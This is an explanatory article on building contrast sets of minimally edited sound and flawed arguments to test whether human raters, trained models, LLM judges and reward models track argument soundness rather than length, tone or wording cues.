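# Contrast sets of sound and unsound arguments for testing argument quality scorers

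## What argument scorers measure and what a contrast set tests

An argument quality scorer is a person or a program that rates how good an argument is, or picks the better of two. Writing tutors, argument search engines and the training of language models all make use of such ratings. A contrast set is a tool for finding out what the ratings respond to. It consists of a test item together with slightly altered versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. For arguments, the smallest useful set is a pair like this one:

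> The city should lower the speed limit on Mill Road. The next town did so on five similar roads. Over two years injuries on those roads fell by a third, while injuries on its other roads stayed level.

> The city should lower the speed limit on Mill Road. The next town did so on five similar roads. Over two years, injuries on those roads fell by a third, while injuries on its other roads fell by the same proportion.

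The two versions differ by only two words and read equally well. Suppose that all the figures are true. In the first version, the comparison with the other roads is some reason to think the speed limit contributed to the fall. In the second, whatever made the whole town safer probably made the five roads safer too, so the reader has no reason left to think the speed limit helped.

A scorer that tracks soundness should give the second version a lower mark than the first, or choose the first when given both. Changing "the next town" to "a neighbouring town" should not affect the mark. The first version is the base argument, the second is a flawed version of it, and the harmless rewording is a control edit.

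### Soundness and persuasiveness

In deductive logic, an argument is sound when its premises are true and its form is valid, meaning that true premises would guarantee the conclusion. Both versions are unsound in this sense because nothing that happened in one town guarantees anything about Mill Road, so we can't use this definition to tell them apart.

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of argument quality and noted that most arguments in ordinary language are defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them. Theorists judge such arguments by their cogency instead. A cogent argument has premises that are acceptable (rationally worthy of belief), relevant (they count for or against the conclusion) and sufficient (together they make it rational to draw the conclusion). Acceptability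 replaces truth because truth is often unclear. From here on, "sound" means cogent.

The edit removes the argument's sufficiency but keeps its acceptability and relevance. The premises of the flawed version above are as believable as before, and the news about the other roads still bears on the conclusion, although it now counts against it.

Cogency is one of three main dimensions in the taxonomy that Wachsmuth and colleagues built from their survey. The taxonomy also has eleven sub-dimensions and a score for overall quality, for a total of fifteen dimensions.

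| Aspect | Main dimension | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency: the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Rhetoric | Effectiveness: the argumentation persuades its audience, or strengthens their agreement | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness of style, arrangement |
| Dialectic | Reasonableness: the argumentation helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency (it answers foreseeable counter-arguments) |

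Persuasiveness, which is how far an argument moves its audience whether or not it is sound, belongs to the rhetorical row. A "strong" argument can mean a persuasive one or a sound one. Wachsmuth and colleagues quote Perelman's question, from a 1969 work on rhetoric, of whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. A scorer usually outputs a single number, and you can't tell from the number alone which of these it measures.

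### Who and what does the scoring

Human scorers are either experts or crowd workers. For the Dagstuhl corpus, which accompanies the 2017 taxonomy, three experts rated 320 posts from debate websites on all fifteen dimensions, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Their agreement was moderate. For the two raters who agreed most, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 for overall quality and 0.44 for cogency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

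Crowds allow much larger collections. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, built IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30k, a set of 30,497 short arguments on 71 controversial topics. Ten crowd workers read each argument and answered a yes/no question: leaving your own opinion aside, would you recommend that a friend use this argument as it stands in a speech on the topic? One of the two scores that the dataset provides is a weighted share of the yes answers:

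score = (summed reliability of the raters who said yes) ÷ (summed reliability of all the raters)

A rater's reliability is their average agreement with other raters, corrected for chance. It averaged only 0.12 on the quality question. The same kind of figure was 0.83 for whether an argument was for or against the topic, so the raters evidently read the arguments but disagreed about which were good.

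Researchers then train models to predict such scores. The best model that Gretz and colleagues tried was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, that took both the topic and the argument as input. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the crowd's weighted scores.

An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare texts, needs no such training. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rate the Dagstuhl posts and reported moderately high agreement with the experts on most dimensions. The instructions mattered a good deal. GPT-3.5 leaned heavily towards "medium" when given the experts' definitions and gave more "high" ratings with definitions simplified for novices. Both models are now out of date, but the practice has spread. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024),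 in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, argued that such models could assess arguments much more reliably than earlier methods, provided that researchers teach them argumentation theory and the setting of the argument.

Reward models are the most influential scorers because developers use their scores to train other models or to select among those models' outputs. Developers train a reward model on preferences between texts so that it can score any text. If it gives bad arguments high scores, training on those scores rewards the other model for producing them.

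### Why agreement with human raters settles so little

Researchers usually validate a scorer by comparing its scores with human ratings. This is an unreliable way to test whether the scorer tracks soundness, because human ratings correlate with features unrelated to reasoning, and the raters were often judging something other than soundness.

Text length illustrates the first problem. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained simple regression models on the Dagstuhl scores, using one type of text feature at a time, and tested each model on topics absent from its training data. A baseline that always guessed the average score missed the experts' mean rating of overall quality by 0.45 points. A model using only length features (such as counts of characters, syllables, words and sentences, and the ratios between them) missed by 0.36. No other type of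 feature did better, and all eight types together did marginally worse, at 0.37. For cogency, supposedly the logical dimension, length alone cut the error from 0.44 to 0.37.

Wachsmuth and Werner acknowledge that some of this may be legitimate, since it takes words to give sufficient reasons, but they still conclude that the result calls the validity of the ratings into question. A scorer could come fairly close to these experts' ratings without evaluating any of an argument's premises.

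Length is also the easier problem to fix. Gretz and colleagues capped their arguments at 210 characters, and the correlation between length and the crowd's score in their data is only 0.21. They take this as evidence that length does not indicate quality there.

It is harder to correct for what the crowd was judging. The question about the speech comes from an earlier dataset, introduced in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), which expected the wording to favour efficient phrasing and penalise typos. The examples that Gretz and colleagues print support this. "Racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor" has the maximum score of 1, though it is a bare assertion. "We should subsidize student loans for reach excelent education" scores 0.05, though it gives a reason of sorts and its most obvious defect is the English.

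Gretz and colleagues examined this more systematically by having three experts rate 100 of the arguments on ten of the fifteen dimensions. Arguments in the top and bottom fifths of the crowd's ranking differed most in global relevance (0.72 points on the three-point scale) and effectiveness (0.64), and less in cogency. In 2017, Wachsmuth and colleagues had similarly thought that the "convincingness" labels in an older crowdsourced dataset actually reflected rhetorical effectiveness.

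Experts rated logic and rhetoric separately in the Dagstuhl corpus, yet their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlate at 0.81. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) reports that rating the main dimensions is hard even for experts, and that crowd workers do comparably well. A high correlation is reasonable in itself, because good reasons help persuade people, but it leaves the corpus with few arguments that are persuasive but unsound, or sound but unpersuasive. Those cases are needed to distinguish a scorer of soundness from a scorer of persuasiveness, because both would agree equally well with the ratings of the other arguments.

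In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet wanted to train a language model on moral dilemmas by rewarding it for good arguments, with the model as its own judge. They first tested the judge, a version of Google's Gemma 4, on 15,000 pairs of arguments on the same topic from IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30k. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as resolved if the judge chose the same argument both times.

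On resolved pairs, the smaller model (4B) chose the argument with the higher crowd score 78.5% of the time, and the larger model (31B) did so 80.4% of the time. The smaller model left 33.5% of all pairs unresolved and the larger left 10.7%, so they chose the higher-scored argument in roughly 52% and 72% of all pairs. Accuracy on resolved pairs was near chance when the crowd scores were close (55.0% and 57.1%) and very high when the scores were far apart (93.3% and 95.0%).

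De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that their judge rates argument quality like human annotators. This is a fair reading of the numbers, but it doesn't show how the judge handles flawed arguments that people like, because a judge would have lost a point for rejecting a fluent fallacy that the crowd preferred. The researchers also caution that accuracy on human-written arguments does not show which aspect of quality drives the judge when it scores a model's output. Training against the 4B judge made the model more decisive, but its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

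### What a contrast set adds

More ratings of the same kind would not help, because they would have the same correlations. A contrast set is built to remove these correlations. The two Mill Road arguments have the same length, topic and tone, so none of these can explain a difference in score.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed contrast sets for language tasks in general. They were concerned that people who write test items leave unintended patterns in them. In SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in examples where the second sentence follows from the first. Such words are surface cues, which predict the label without any assessment of the reasoning. A model can learn these cues and do well on a test set that the same people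 wrote. To make a contrast set, experts make small changes to items from the test set, altering the correct answer but leaving the cues in place.

The definition is short. Let x be the original item, and let d(x, x′) measure how far another item x′ is from it. All items with d(x, x′) < ε, together with their correct labels y′, form the local decision boundary around x. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from that neighbourhood, typically one in which y′ differs from the label of x. Gardner and colleagues did not specify d and left it to expert judgement what counts as a small change. If ŷ is the model's prediction for x′, the model passes the set when

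ŷ = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

and contrast consistency is the share of sets that it passes. In their reported figures the model must also get the original item right.

Consistency is a stricter measure than accuracy. A scorer that answers "sound" to everything gets one of the two Mill Road arguments right, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is zero. A scorer that guesses at random also has 50% accuracy on average, but it gets both arguments right in only a quarter of such pairs. When a scorer gives ratings instead of labels, researchers separately measure how much its ratings respond to planted flaws (sensitivity) and whether they stay the same under control edits (invariance).

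Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets. For each set, they tested a model that was at or near the state of the art at the time.

| Dataset and task | Model | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two images? | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | CogCompTime2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
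| UD English: what does a phrase attach to? | Biaffine + ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is a perspective for or against a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP: reading with arithmetic | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: who or what does the text refer to? | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a passage to a new situation | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
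| MC-TACO: common sense about time | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The rows use different metrics, so they cannot be compared directly. Every model scored lower on the altered items, and the largest decline was about 25 points, on DROP. Difficulty alone does not explain these declines, because when the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, each answering only items they had not written, their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points.

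Of the ten datasets, PERSPECTRUM comes closest to argument scoring, and it shows one of the smaller drops in model performance. A typical edit changes "Should uniforms be worn at school" to "Should uniforms be banned at school", which turns a perspective against the claim into one for it. This tests whether a model can tell which side a reason is on, but none of the datasets tests whether a model can tell if the reason is good.

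The edits in a contrast set typically change the correct answer, to test whether the model's answer changes with it. An adversarial example instead changes the input so that the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, because that would bias the set towards that model's weaknesses. Control edits, like adversarial examples, leave the correct answer unchanged, but writing them doesn't require searching for wording that makes a particular scorer fail.

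Passing a contrast set proves little about a scorer. Gardner and colleagues say their sets have only negative predictive power, because nobody can write and label every item close to the original. A scorer that marks down the second Mill Road argument might still miss a false injury figure, or a version in which the five roads are nothing like Mill Road. Failure is more informative, provided the second argument really is worse and differs from the first only in the flaw. A scorer that rates the two alike has then missed the flaw, even if it agrees closely with the crowd on other arguments.

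## Three ways to make a sound argument unsound

Someone who wants to plant a flaw in a cogent argument can do so in three ways:

- Breaking the inference leaves the premises true but makes them irrelevant to the conclusion, or too weak to support it.
- Removing the support puts an assertion in place of the evidence, or makes the claim wider or firmer than the evidence allows.
- Falsifying a premise changes a number, a name or a relation, but the conclusion would still follow if the premise were true.

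The Mill Road edit broke the inference. To compare all three, it helps to apply them to the same argument.

### A worked example

The argument below is an invented illustration, not an item from a dataset, but the trial and its figures are real.

> The Salk vaccine protected children against polio. In a 1954 trial, about 400,000 children received, at random, either the vaccine or a dummy injection. Neither their families nor their doctors knew which one a child had received. Of the vaccinated children, 28 in every 100,000 later got polio, compared with 71 in every 100,000 of the others.

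The three flawed versions and the control edit change only the last sentence.

| Version | Last sentence | What should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Inference broken | Polio later struck 28 in every 100,000 of the vaccinated children and spared the other 99,972 in every 100,000. | Sufficiency |
| Support removed | The vaccine gave protection to the 200,000 children who received it and none to the 200,000 who did not. | Sufficiency, and acceptability for anyone who doubts the claim |
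| Premise falsified | Polio later struck 28 in every 100,000 of the vaccinated children and 171 in every 100,000 of the others. | Acceptability |
| Control edit | Of the vaccinated children, polio later struck 28 in every 100,000, and of the others, 71 in every 100,000. | Nothing |

All five versions have 55 words, the same flat tone and the same conclusion. The conclusion is true, so a scorer that checks only whether the Salk vaccine worked will give all five the same mark.

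In the version with the broken inference, both figures are correct. But polio was also rare among unvaccinated children. Of every 100,000 who got the dummy injection, 99,929 did not get polio. Without that comparison, the reader can't tell whether the vaccine made any difference.

The version without support repeats the conclusion and adds the number of children. It gives no reason to accept the conclusion to readers who don't already believe that the vaccine worked. This edit is the least clear-cut, because the new sentence still has two numbers, compared with four in the original, and a charitable reader could take it as a loose summary of what the trial found. Human raters should confirm that it is worse than the original before anyone uses it.

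The version with the false premise keeps the inference intact. If the rate in the other group had been 171, the case for the vaccine would have been stronger. A scorer that evaluates the reasoning but not the facts might therefore rank this version above the base argument.

The control edit has the same nineteen words as the original sentence in a different order, and a lower score for the edit is a false alarm.

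### Breaking the inference

In a non sequitur, the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises are irrelevant to it. Someone might argue that the vaccine worked because the trial had so many volunteers, which is true but irrelevant. Post hoc reasoning and hasty generalisation use premises that are relevant but insufficient. Post hoc reasoning takes one event to be the cause of another because it came first. Polio declined in the United States after the vaccine went on sale, but that alone doesn't show that the vaccine caused the decline, because case numbers had always risen and fallen sharply from year to year. A hasty generalisation relies on too few cases, or on unusual ones, such as two vaccinated brothers who stayed well during an outbreak.

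*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) uses the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton to find an argument's weak point more systematically. Walton catalogued more than sixty argumentation schemes, which are patterns of everyday inference. Each scheme has critical questions that a good argument of that kind must be able to answer. For an appeal to expert opinion, one question is whether the person cited is a genuine expert in the relevant field. An argument about the climate that cites a named climatologist passes this test, but it fails if a talk-show host is cited instead.

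This means writers can identify the scheme, choose one critical question, and change the argument so that the question no longer has a good answer. In the vaccine example, the question is whether the children would have fared just as well without the vaccine. The rate of 71 answers it, and the edit removes that answer. This method suits some fallacies better than others. Singh and colleagues matched eight fallacy types to schemes and found a direct match for five. The other three, false dilemmas, appeals to nature and appeals to worse problems, fitted Walton's catalogue less closely.

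### Removing the support

The two ways to leave a claim unsupported are to replace the evidence with assertion and to keep the evidence but enlarge the claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the second, overclaiming, into two kinds in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*.

Scope edits make a claim cover more situations. They widen the population, extend the claim to a neighbouring field, strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "most") or present one observation as something that holds generally. Strength edits make the claim stronger without changing which situations it covers, by deleting a hedge, dropping the conditions under which researchers saw the effect, or adding an intensifier. In the vaccine argument, "protected people of all ages" would be a scope edit, because the trial tested only children. "Made children immune to polio" would be a strength edit, because 28 in every 100,000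 vaccinated children still caught it.

The distinction between widening a claim and making it firmer is worth keeping because LLM judges noticed widened claims more readily in tests by Chen and colleagues. But the two are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues' own example of widening changes "the method may improve performance in this basin" to "the method improves performance in all basins", which also drops "may", a strength edit by their definition.

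Enlarging the claim changes the conclusion, while replacing the evidence does not. A scorer might then give the flawed version a lower score because of its new conclusion, without detecting that the evidence no longer supports it. The vaccine versions avoid this by keeping the conclusion fixed, but a contrast set that leaves out enlarged claims would miss a very common way of arguing badly. It makes sense to include them and report their results separately.

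### Falsifying a premise

A scorer can detect that the figure of 171 is false only if it has information about the trial. If it doesn't, its failure to detect the error doesn't show how it treats premises it can identify as false.

One remedy is to ask for the fact first. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do this for LoFa, a benchmark that measures whether LLMs abandon a correct answer when someone argues against it. They ask the model the question alone and drop the item if the model gets it wrong. A tester could likewise ask a scorer for the two polio rates before showing it the argument. The other remedy is to supply a reference text with the correct figures, so that the test measures whether the scorer checks the argument against the text rather than whether it remembers the figures.

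The editor also has to leave the inference unchanged. Swapping the two polio rates would make the premise false, but the figures would then count against the vaccine, so a scorer could reject the argument on its logic without checking any facts.

### Writing pairs by hand

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset write its contrast sets, because they understand best what it should test. The builders first list the phenomena of interest, then draw items from the test set and edit them accordingly. For most of the paper's ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, which comes to about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Edits to sentences with a full grammatical analysis took 15 minutes each. Editing arguments is probably nearer the slow end, since the writer must plant a flaw, check facts and match length.

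Writing the arguments by hand gives the most control over each edit but is hard to do at scale. According to Singh and colleagues, a 2023 study by Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence tested classifiers on fourteen handwritten arguments, one valid and one fallacious for each of seven schemes. With only seven pairs, a single pair changes the result by 14 percentage points. A small group of writers may also introduce its own surface cues.

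### Having a language model write them

Gardner and colleagues thought that simple automatic methods, such as translating a text into another language and back, could produce some of the easier variations. They were sceptical about automating edits that change the correct answer, because this usually requires a model that can already do the task. Similarly, a model that plants flaws in arguments will mislabel some of what it writes if it can't tell a sound argument from an unsound one, so people have to check the results.

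*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) describes such a procedure, used to test whether simulated justices would challenge an advocate's faulty reasoning. GPT-4o wrote a justice's question about an opening statement, then wrote replies from the advocate that each contained one of ten types of error. Some were factual errors, such as misstating a legal precedent, and others were errors of reasoning, such as generalising from an unrepresentative sample. The researchers reviewed every sample by hand and prepared a human-reviewed explanation of the error in each reply, so that a simulated justice got credit only for catching that error.

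Anyone building a contrast set could adopt these explanations. The replies themselves are less useful because GPT-4o wrote them as flawed replies from the start, so they have no sound versions to be compared with.

A model that has to write persuasively may also add flaws besides the intended one. To build LoFa, Shen and colleagues had one program collect true facts from Wikipedia while another model, DeepSeek-R1, generated false ones to support a wrong answer. Ten writing agents, one for each type of fallacy, then received both sets and wrote the arguments. Another agent checked whether each argument contained its assigned fallacy and sent failures back for rewriting. This produced 19,492 arguments on 1,952 questions, and in a trial the checking agent agreed with a panel of five people more than 95% of the time. But because the agent was checking for the fallacy, an argument could pass even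 if it also contained invented facts.

Models can also write control edits, which need the same scrutiny. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), a study of how emotional wording affects people's ability to spot fallacies, used LLMs to change the emotional framing of existing arguments. Annotators judged whether each rewrite was coherent and kept the original reasoning from evidence to claim. The paper also reports how many words each kind of rewriting added. An edit that changes the reasoning no longer works as a control, and one that adds many words introduces a surface cue.

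### Generating them from logical rules

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, use formal rules to define each fallacy. They began with 502 posts from a Reddit forum for deliberately silly science questions and labelled them with fourteen fallacy types. Three types made up about 80% of the labels, and eight had fewer than ten examples each. To fill the gaps, they built SmartyPat, a generator that covers eleven of the types.

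SmartyPat uses Prolog, a programming language in which the user states facts and rules and the software finds every combination of facts that satisfies a rule. The fallacy of composition, for instance, credits a whole with a property that only a part of it has. Its rule is:

pd(X, Π, Ω) :- HP(X, Π), IPO(X, Ω), LP(Ω, Π)

The fallacy is possible when X has property Π, X is part of Ω, and Ω lacks Π. In the researchers' example, a chimney survives fire and is part of a building, but the building does not survive fire. It is a fallacy to conclude that the building must survive because its chimney does.

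The researchers write the rule and some example facts, and Claude 3.7 supplies more facts of the same form. Prolog then picks out the combinations that satisfy the rule, and the language model turns each combination into a fluent sentence.

GPT-4o rated the resulting sentences from 0 to 3 for how well they matched the intended fallacy. SmartyPat's averages for the eleven fallacy types ranged from 2.83 to 3.00, compared with 1.78 to 2.60 for Claude 3.7 working only from definitions and examples. Human annotators who labelled SmartyPat's sentences agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77.

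The rules control the form of the reasoning, but Prolog does not check whether the facts it receives are true. One of the researchers' examples of wrongly assuming that effects add up includes the "fact" that brushing your teeth once for 14 minutes keeps them healthy for a week. This is false, so the example has a false premise as well as its intended flaw. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that model-written facts may not always fit the rules and that some labels may therefore be wrong.

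SmartyPat also produces no sound twins. Its sound examples are 502 sentences of similar length from ordinary web text, which a scorer could tell from jokes about chimneys by topic alone. Twins could in principle be made by changing the last condition of the composition rule so that the whole does have the property. This allows a sound argument of the same shape, such as "The chimney contains asbestos and is part of the building, so the building contains asbestos."

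### Repairing real fallacies

The reverse route starts with a fallacious argument that someone actually made and turns it into a sound one. In *DISPUTool 3.0*, Goffredo, Dore and colleagues (2025) present a web tool that finds fallacies in political debates and suggests repairs. To train and test the repair models, they created FallacyFix, which pairs 747 fallacious passages from US presidential debates with repaired versions.

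The flaws are realistic, but almost all of them are matters of tone. Loaded language accounts for 56% of the set, flag-waving for 20%, appeals to pity for 11%, appeals to fear for 8% and appeals to popular opinion for 5%. The repairs mostly delete or soften the offending words, so they change the tone, which a contrast set should hold fixed.

In one example, a candidate says that he "rolled the dice" and put his career on the line for the future of America. The repair deletes that sentence, which cuts the passage from 45 words to 21 and leaves only a remark about not seeking more power and another about numbers not meaning a thing. The passage is calmer, but it is hardly a sound argument because it gives no reason for either remark.

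Seventeen volunteers rated 15 repairs written by the best-performing models. On a five-point scale, the repairs averaged 4.17 for suitability, 4.03 for relevance and 3.76 for cogency. Goffredo and colleagues define cogency as both logical coherence and persuasiveness, which a contrast set is supposed to separate.

Repairing an argument is harder than damaging one because a single change can ruin a good argument, but a bad argument may need evidence that doesn't exist. Goffredo and colleagues also point out that the same fallacy can have several valid repairs.

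Singh and colleagues also start from fallacies, but have Gemini 2.5 Flash write each sound counterpart from scratch, on the same topic and with similar length and register. They avoid minimal edits because a detector that flags a lightly repaired fallacy may be reacting to words left over from the original. This is a good reason when the detector is run only on the repaired text, but it matters much less when a tester compares the scores of both versions, because those words appear in both.

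Writing counterparts from scratch also gives up some control over how they differ from the originals. On their main dataset, a DeepSeek model checked 783 counterparts and rejected 128, of which 124 had switched to a different argumentation scheme.

### Grading flaws by severity

A scorer's result depends heavily on how obvious the flaws are. A scorer that catches 95% of gross flaws and 25% of subtle ones will catch 81% of the flaws in a set where four in five are gross, and 39% in a set where four in five are subtle. Neither total describes the scorer well, and someone comparing two scorers tested on different sets could easily rank them in the wrong order.

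Examples of the same fallacy types can differ a good deal in difficulty. Xu and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o named the right fallacy in 87% of SmartyPat's generated sentences and 41% of the forum posts, averaged over eleven types. They attribute such differences to the more explicit structure of the generated sentences.

The number of changed words is a poor guide to severity. Chen and colleagues note that a two-word change to a quantifier can alter the correct verdict, while rewriting a paragraph can leave it unchanged. In the vaccine argument, changing 71 to 74 makes the premise false but leaves the conclusion as well supported as before, so a scorer that gives both versions the same score is arguably correct. Many readers would find a change from 71 to 7,100 absurd even if they had never heard of the trial.

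The grade therefore depends on how much support the argument loses and how much a reader must know or work out to notice the flaw. Human raters should judge both before any scorer is run on the items, so that no one is tempted to call a flaw subtle because a favoured scorer missed it.

### Why each version needs a single flaw

Changing one word can introduce two flaws. If "Chance decided who got which" becomes "Age decided who got which", the premise is false. The comparison is also weaker, because children of different ages may differ in their risk of polio. A lower score could mean that the scorer had information about how the trial worked, or that it detected the problem with comparing different age groups. If the score stays the same, the scorer missed both flaws, but it might have detected either one in a plainer form.

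The LoFa arguments raise this problem on a larger scale. On one of the benchmark's four datasets, GPT-4, tested in mid-2025, kept its correct answer against only 39.2% of the appeals to authority. Shen and colleagues describe this as deference to fabricated signs of authority. But if the authority is fabricated, the model may have accepted a false premise rather than a bad inference. If an expert really had said those things, they might have been worth listening to. The researchers first check that the model rejects the wrong answer on its own, but this doesn't separate the effect of the invented evidence from that of the fallacy.

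If each version has only one flaw, a tester can label each edit by type and report results for each type. Gardner and colleagues did this for some of their datasets. On DROP, the arithmetic reading dataset, the model scored 67.5 when an edit added a reasoning step and 47.3 when it changed the order of events. The model's overall score did not show this difference.

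## Keeping length, tone and wording from giving the answer away

An edit that adds a single flaw to an argument can also change the text in other ways. If the flawed versions in a set tend to be shorter, or to use the word "all", a scorer can identify them without assessing the arguments. Researchers found a severe case of this problem in a 2018 test of argument comprehension.

### How BERT scored 77% without the arguments

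The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is an assumption, usually unstated, that links a reason to a claim. The model must choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim, as in this item:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google |
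| Correct warrant | Other search engines do not redirect to Google |
| Alternative | All other search engines redirect to Google |

If the alternative were true, people who tried to avoid Google would end up there anyway, so the reason would no longer count in Google's favour. The task's creators wrote every alternative to lead to the opposite claim.

Only one system in a 2018 competition scored above 60% on this task. BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, only three points below the average for untrained people. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found their own result hard to believe, because the Google item requires some knowledge of monopolies and web redirects, and BERT had only 1,210 training examples.

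They found that BERT was relying on cue words in the warrants, above all "not". Three quantities describe how useful a cue k is in a dataset of n items:

- Applicability, α, is the number of items in which k occurs in one warrant but not in the other.
- Productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the warrant containing k is correct.
- Coverage is α ÷ n, the share of all items to which the cue applies.

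A cue helps in choosing between two warrants if its productivity is above 50%. Across the whole dataset, "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. Its productivity was only 52% in the test items, so "not" can't explain BERT's score by itself. But it was one of many cues. Others included "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot".

Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone. The best run still scored 71%, even though there is no argument to complete without a claim or a reason. Adding the reasons raised the best score by four points, and adding the claims instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the whole 77%. This sum is rough because it uses the best of 20 runs each time. The median score fell from 67.5% to 57.4% when they added the reasons, and to 50.3% when they added the claims instead.

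Their second test is more convincing. Since each alternative supports the opposite claim, negating the claim makes the alternative the correct warrant. "Google is a harmful monopoly" needs the assumption that all other search engines redirect to Google. Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of this kind for every item. Wherever "not" had pointed to the correct warrant it now also pointed to the wrong one, and vice versa, so its productivity became

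(πα + (1 − π)α) ÷ 2α = 1/2

The cue is as common as before, but it no longer predicts the correct answer. On the balanced test items, BERT's best score was 53% and its average was 50%, which is chance level.

Mirroring did not remove every cue. When Niven and Kao included the negated items in the training data, BERT again scored above chance. They attribute this to patterns that span claims and warrants. For example, claims containing "not" might tend to go with warrants containing "not". Their main test avoided the problem because such patterns differed between the training and test items.

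Newer models do much better on the task. In *ArgBench* (2026), Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues tested several language models from 2024 and 2025, giving each one four worked examples first. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.908, Qwen3 32B scored 0.876 and Mistral 22B scored 0.779. These scores are macro F1, which is close to accuracy when both answers are equally common. People with training had an accuracy of 90.9%.

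ArgBench lists the original 2018 data as its source, so these scores don't measure how well the models do once the cues are balanced. Four examples give a model little chance to learn the cues, so the cues are a less likely explanation for these scores than they were for BERT's. But the items had been public for years, and the models may have seen them in training.

### Matching the two versions

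Writers of contrast sets can avoid many cues by making the two versions of each argument as alike as possible. They start by giving both versions the same conclusion, as in the vaccine example.

Chen and colleagues required each edited sentence to stay within 10% of the original's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). They discarded 24.2% of their generated pairs before annotation, mostly for breaking this rule.

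Keeping lengths within a tolerance is not enough when a scorer sees both versions together. The sound Mill Road argument has 38 words and the flawed one has 41, a difference of about 8%. If the flawed version were slightly longer in every pair, the rule "choose the shorter argument" would always be right. Changing "stayed level" to "stayed at the same level" in the sound version gives both versions 41 words. Where an exact match isn't possible, the flawed version should be longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, by similar amounts.

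Adding filler to the shorter version can change the argument. Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing what they claimed, but it added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which make extra claims. For 67.4% of the first batch of 46 sentences, most annotators thought one version went beyond the evidence. Three rewrites of the prompt did not solve the problem, but a program that checked each sentence against a fixed list of such phrases cut the rate to 10.9%.

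Readability can differ even when length doesn't. A common measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The repaired Mill Road versions differ by one syllable, or about 0.3 of a grade. Larger gaps are easy to miss. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) wrote pairs of instructions meant to ask LLM judges the same question in different words, and found that some pairs differed by up to 3.7 grades.

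Register and hedging are harder to count. Chen and colleagues used a model from a different family than the one that wrote the edits to check that, apart from the intended change, both versions sounded equally formal and equally hedged. The model also rejected pairs in which either version referred to its source with a phrase like "this study". Another check required both versions to state the same facts, which someone planting false premises would need to adapt.

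Formatting can also sway LLM judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown (simple markup for headings, bold type and lists). Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 meant no preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time on average.

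Soumik's results show that length bias differs between models, so a tester can't simply correct for it afterwards. On the same kind of scale, Llama (0.44), Gemini Pro (0.40) and Gemini Flash (0.24) preferred answers that were longer but no better, GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may have different biases. Matching the versions for length works whether a scorer prefers longer or shorter answers.

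### Giving both versions the same history

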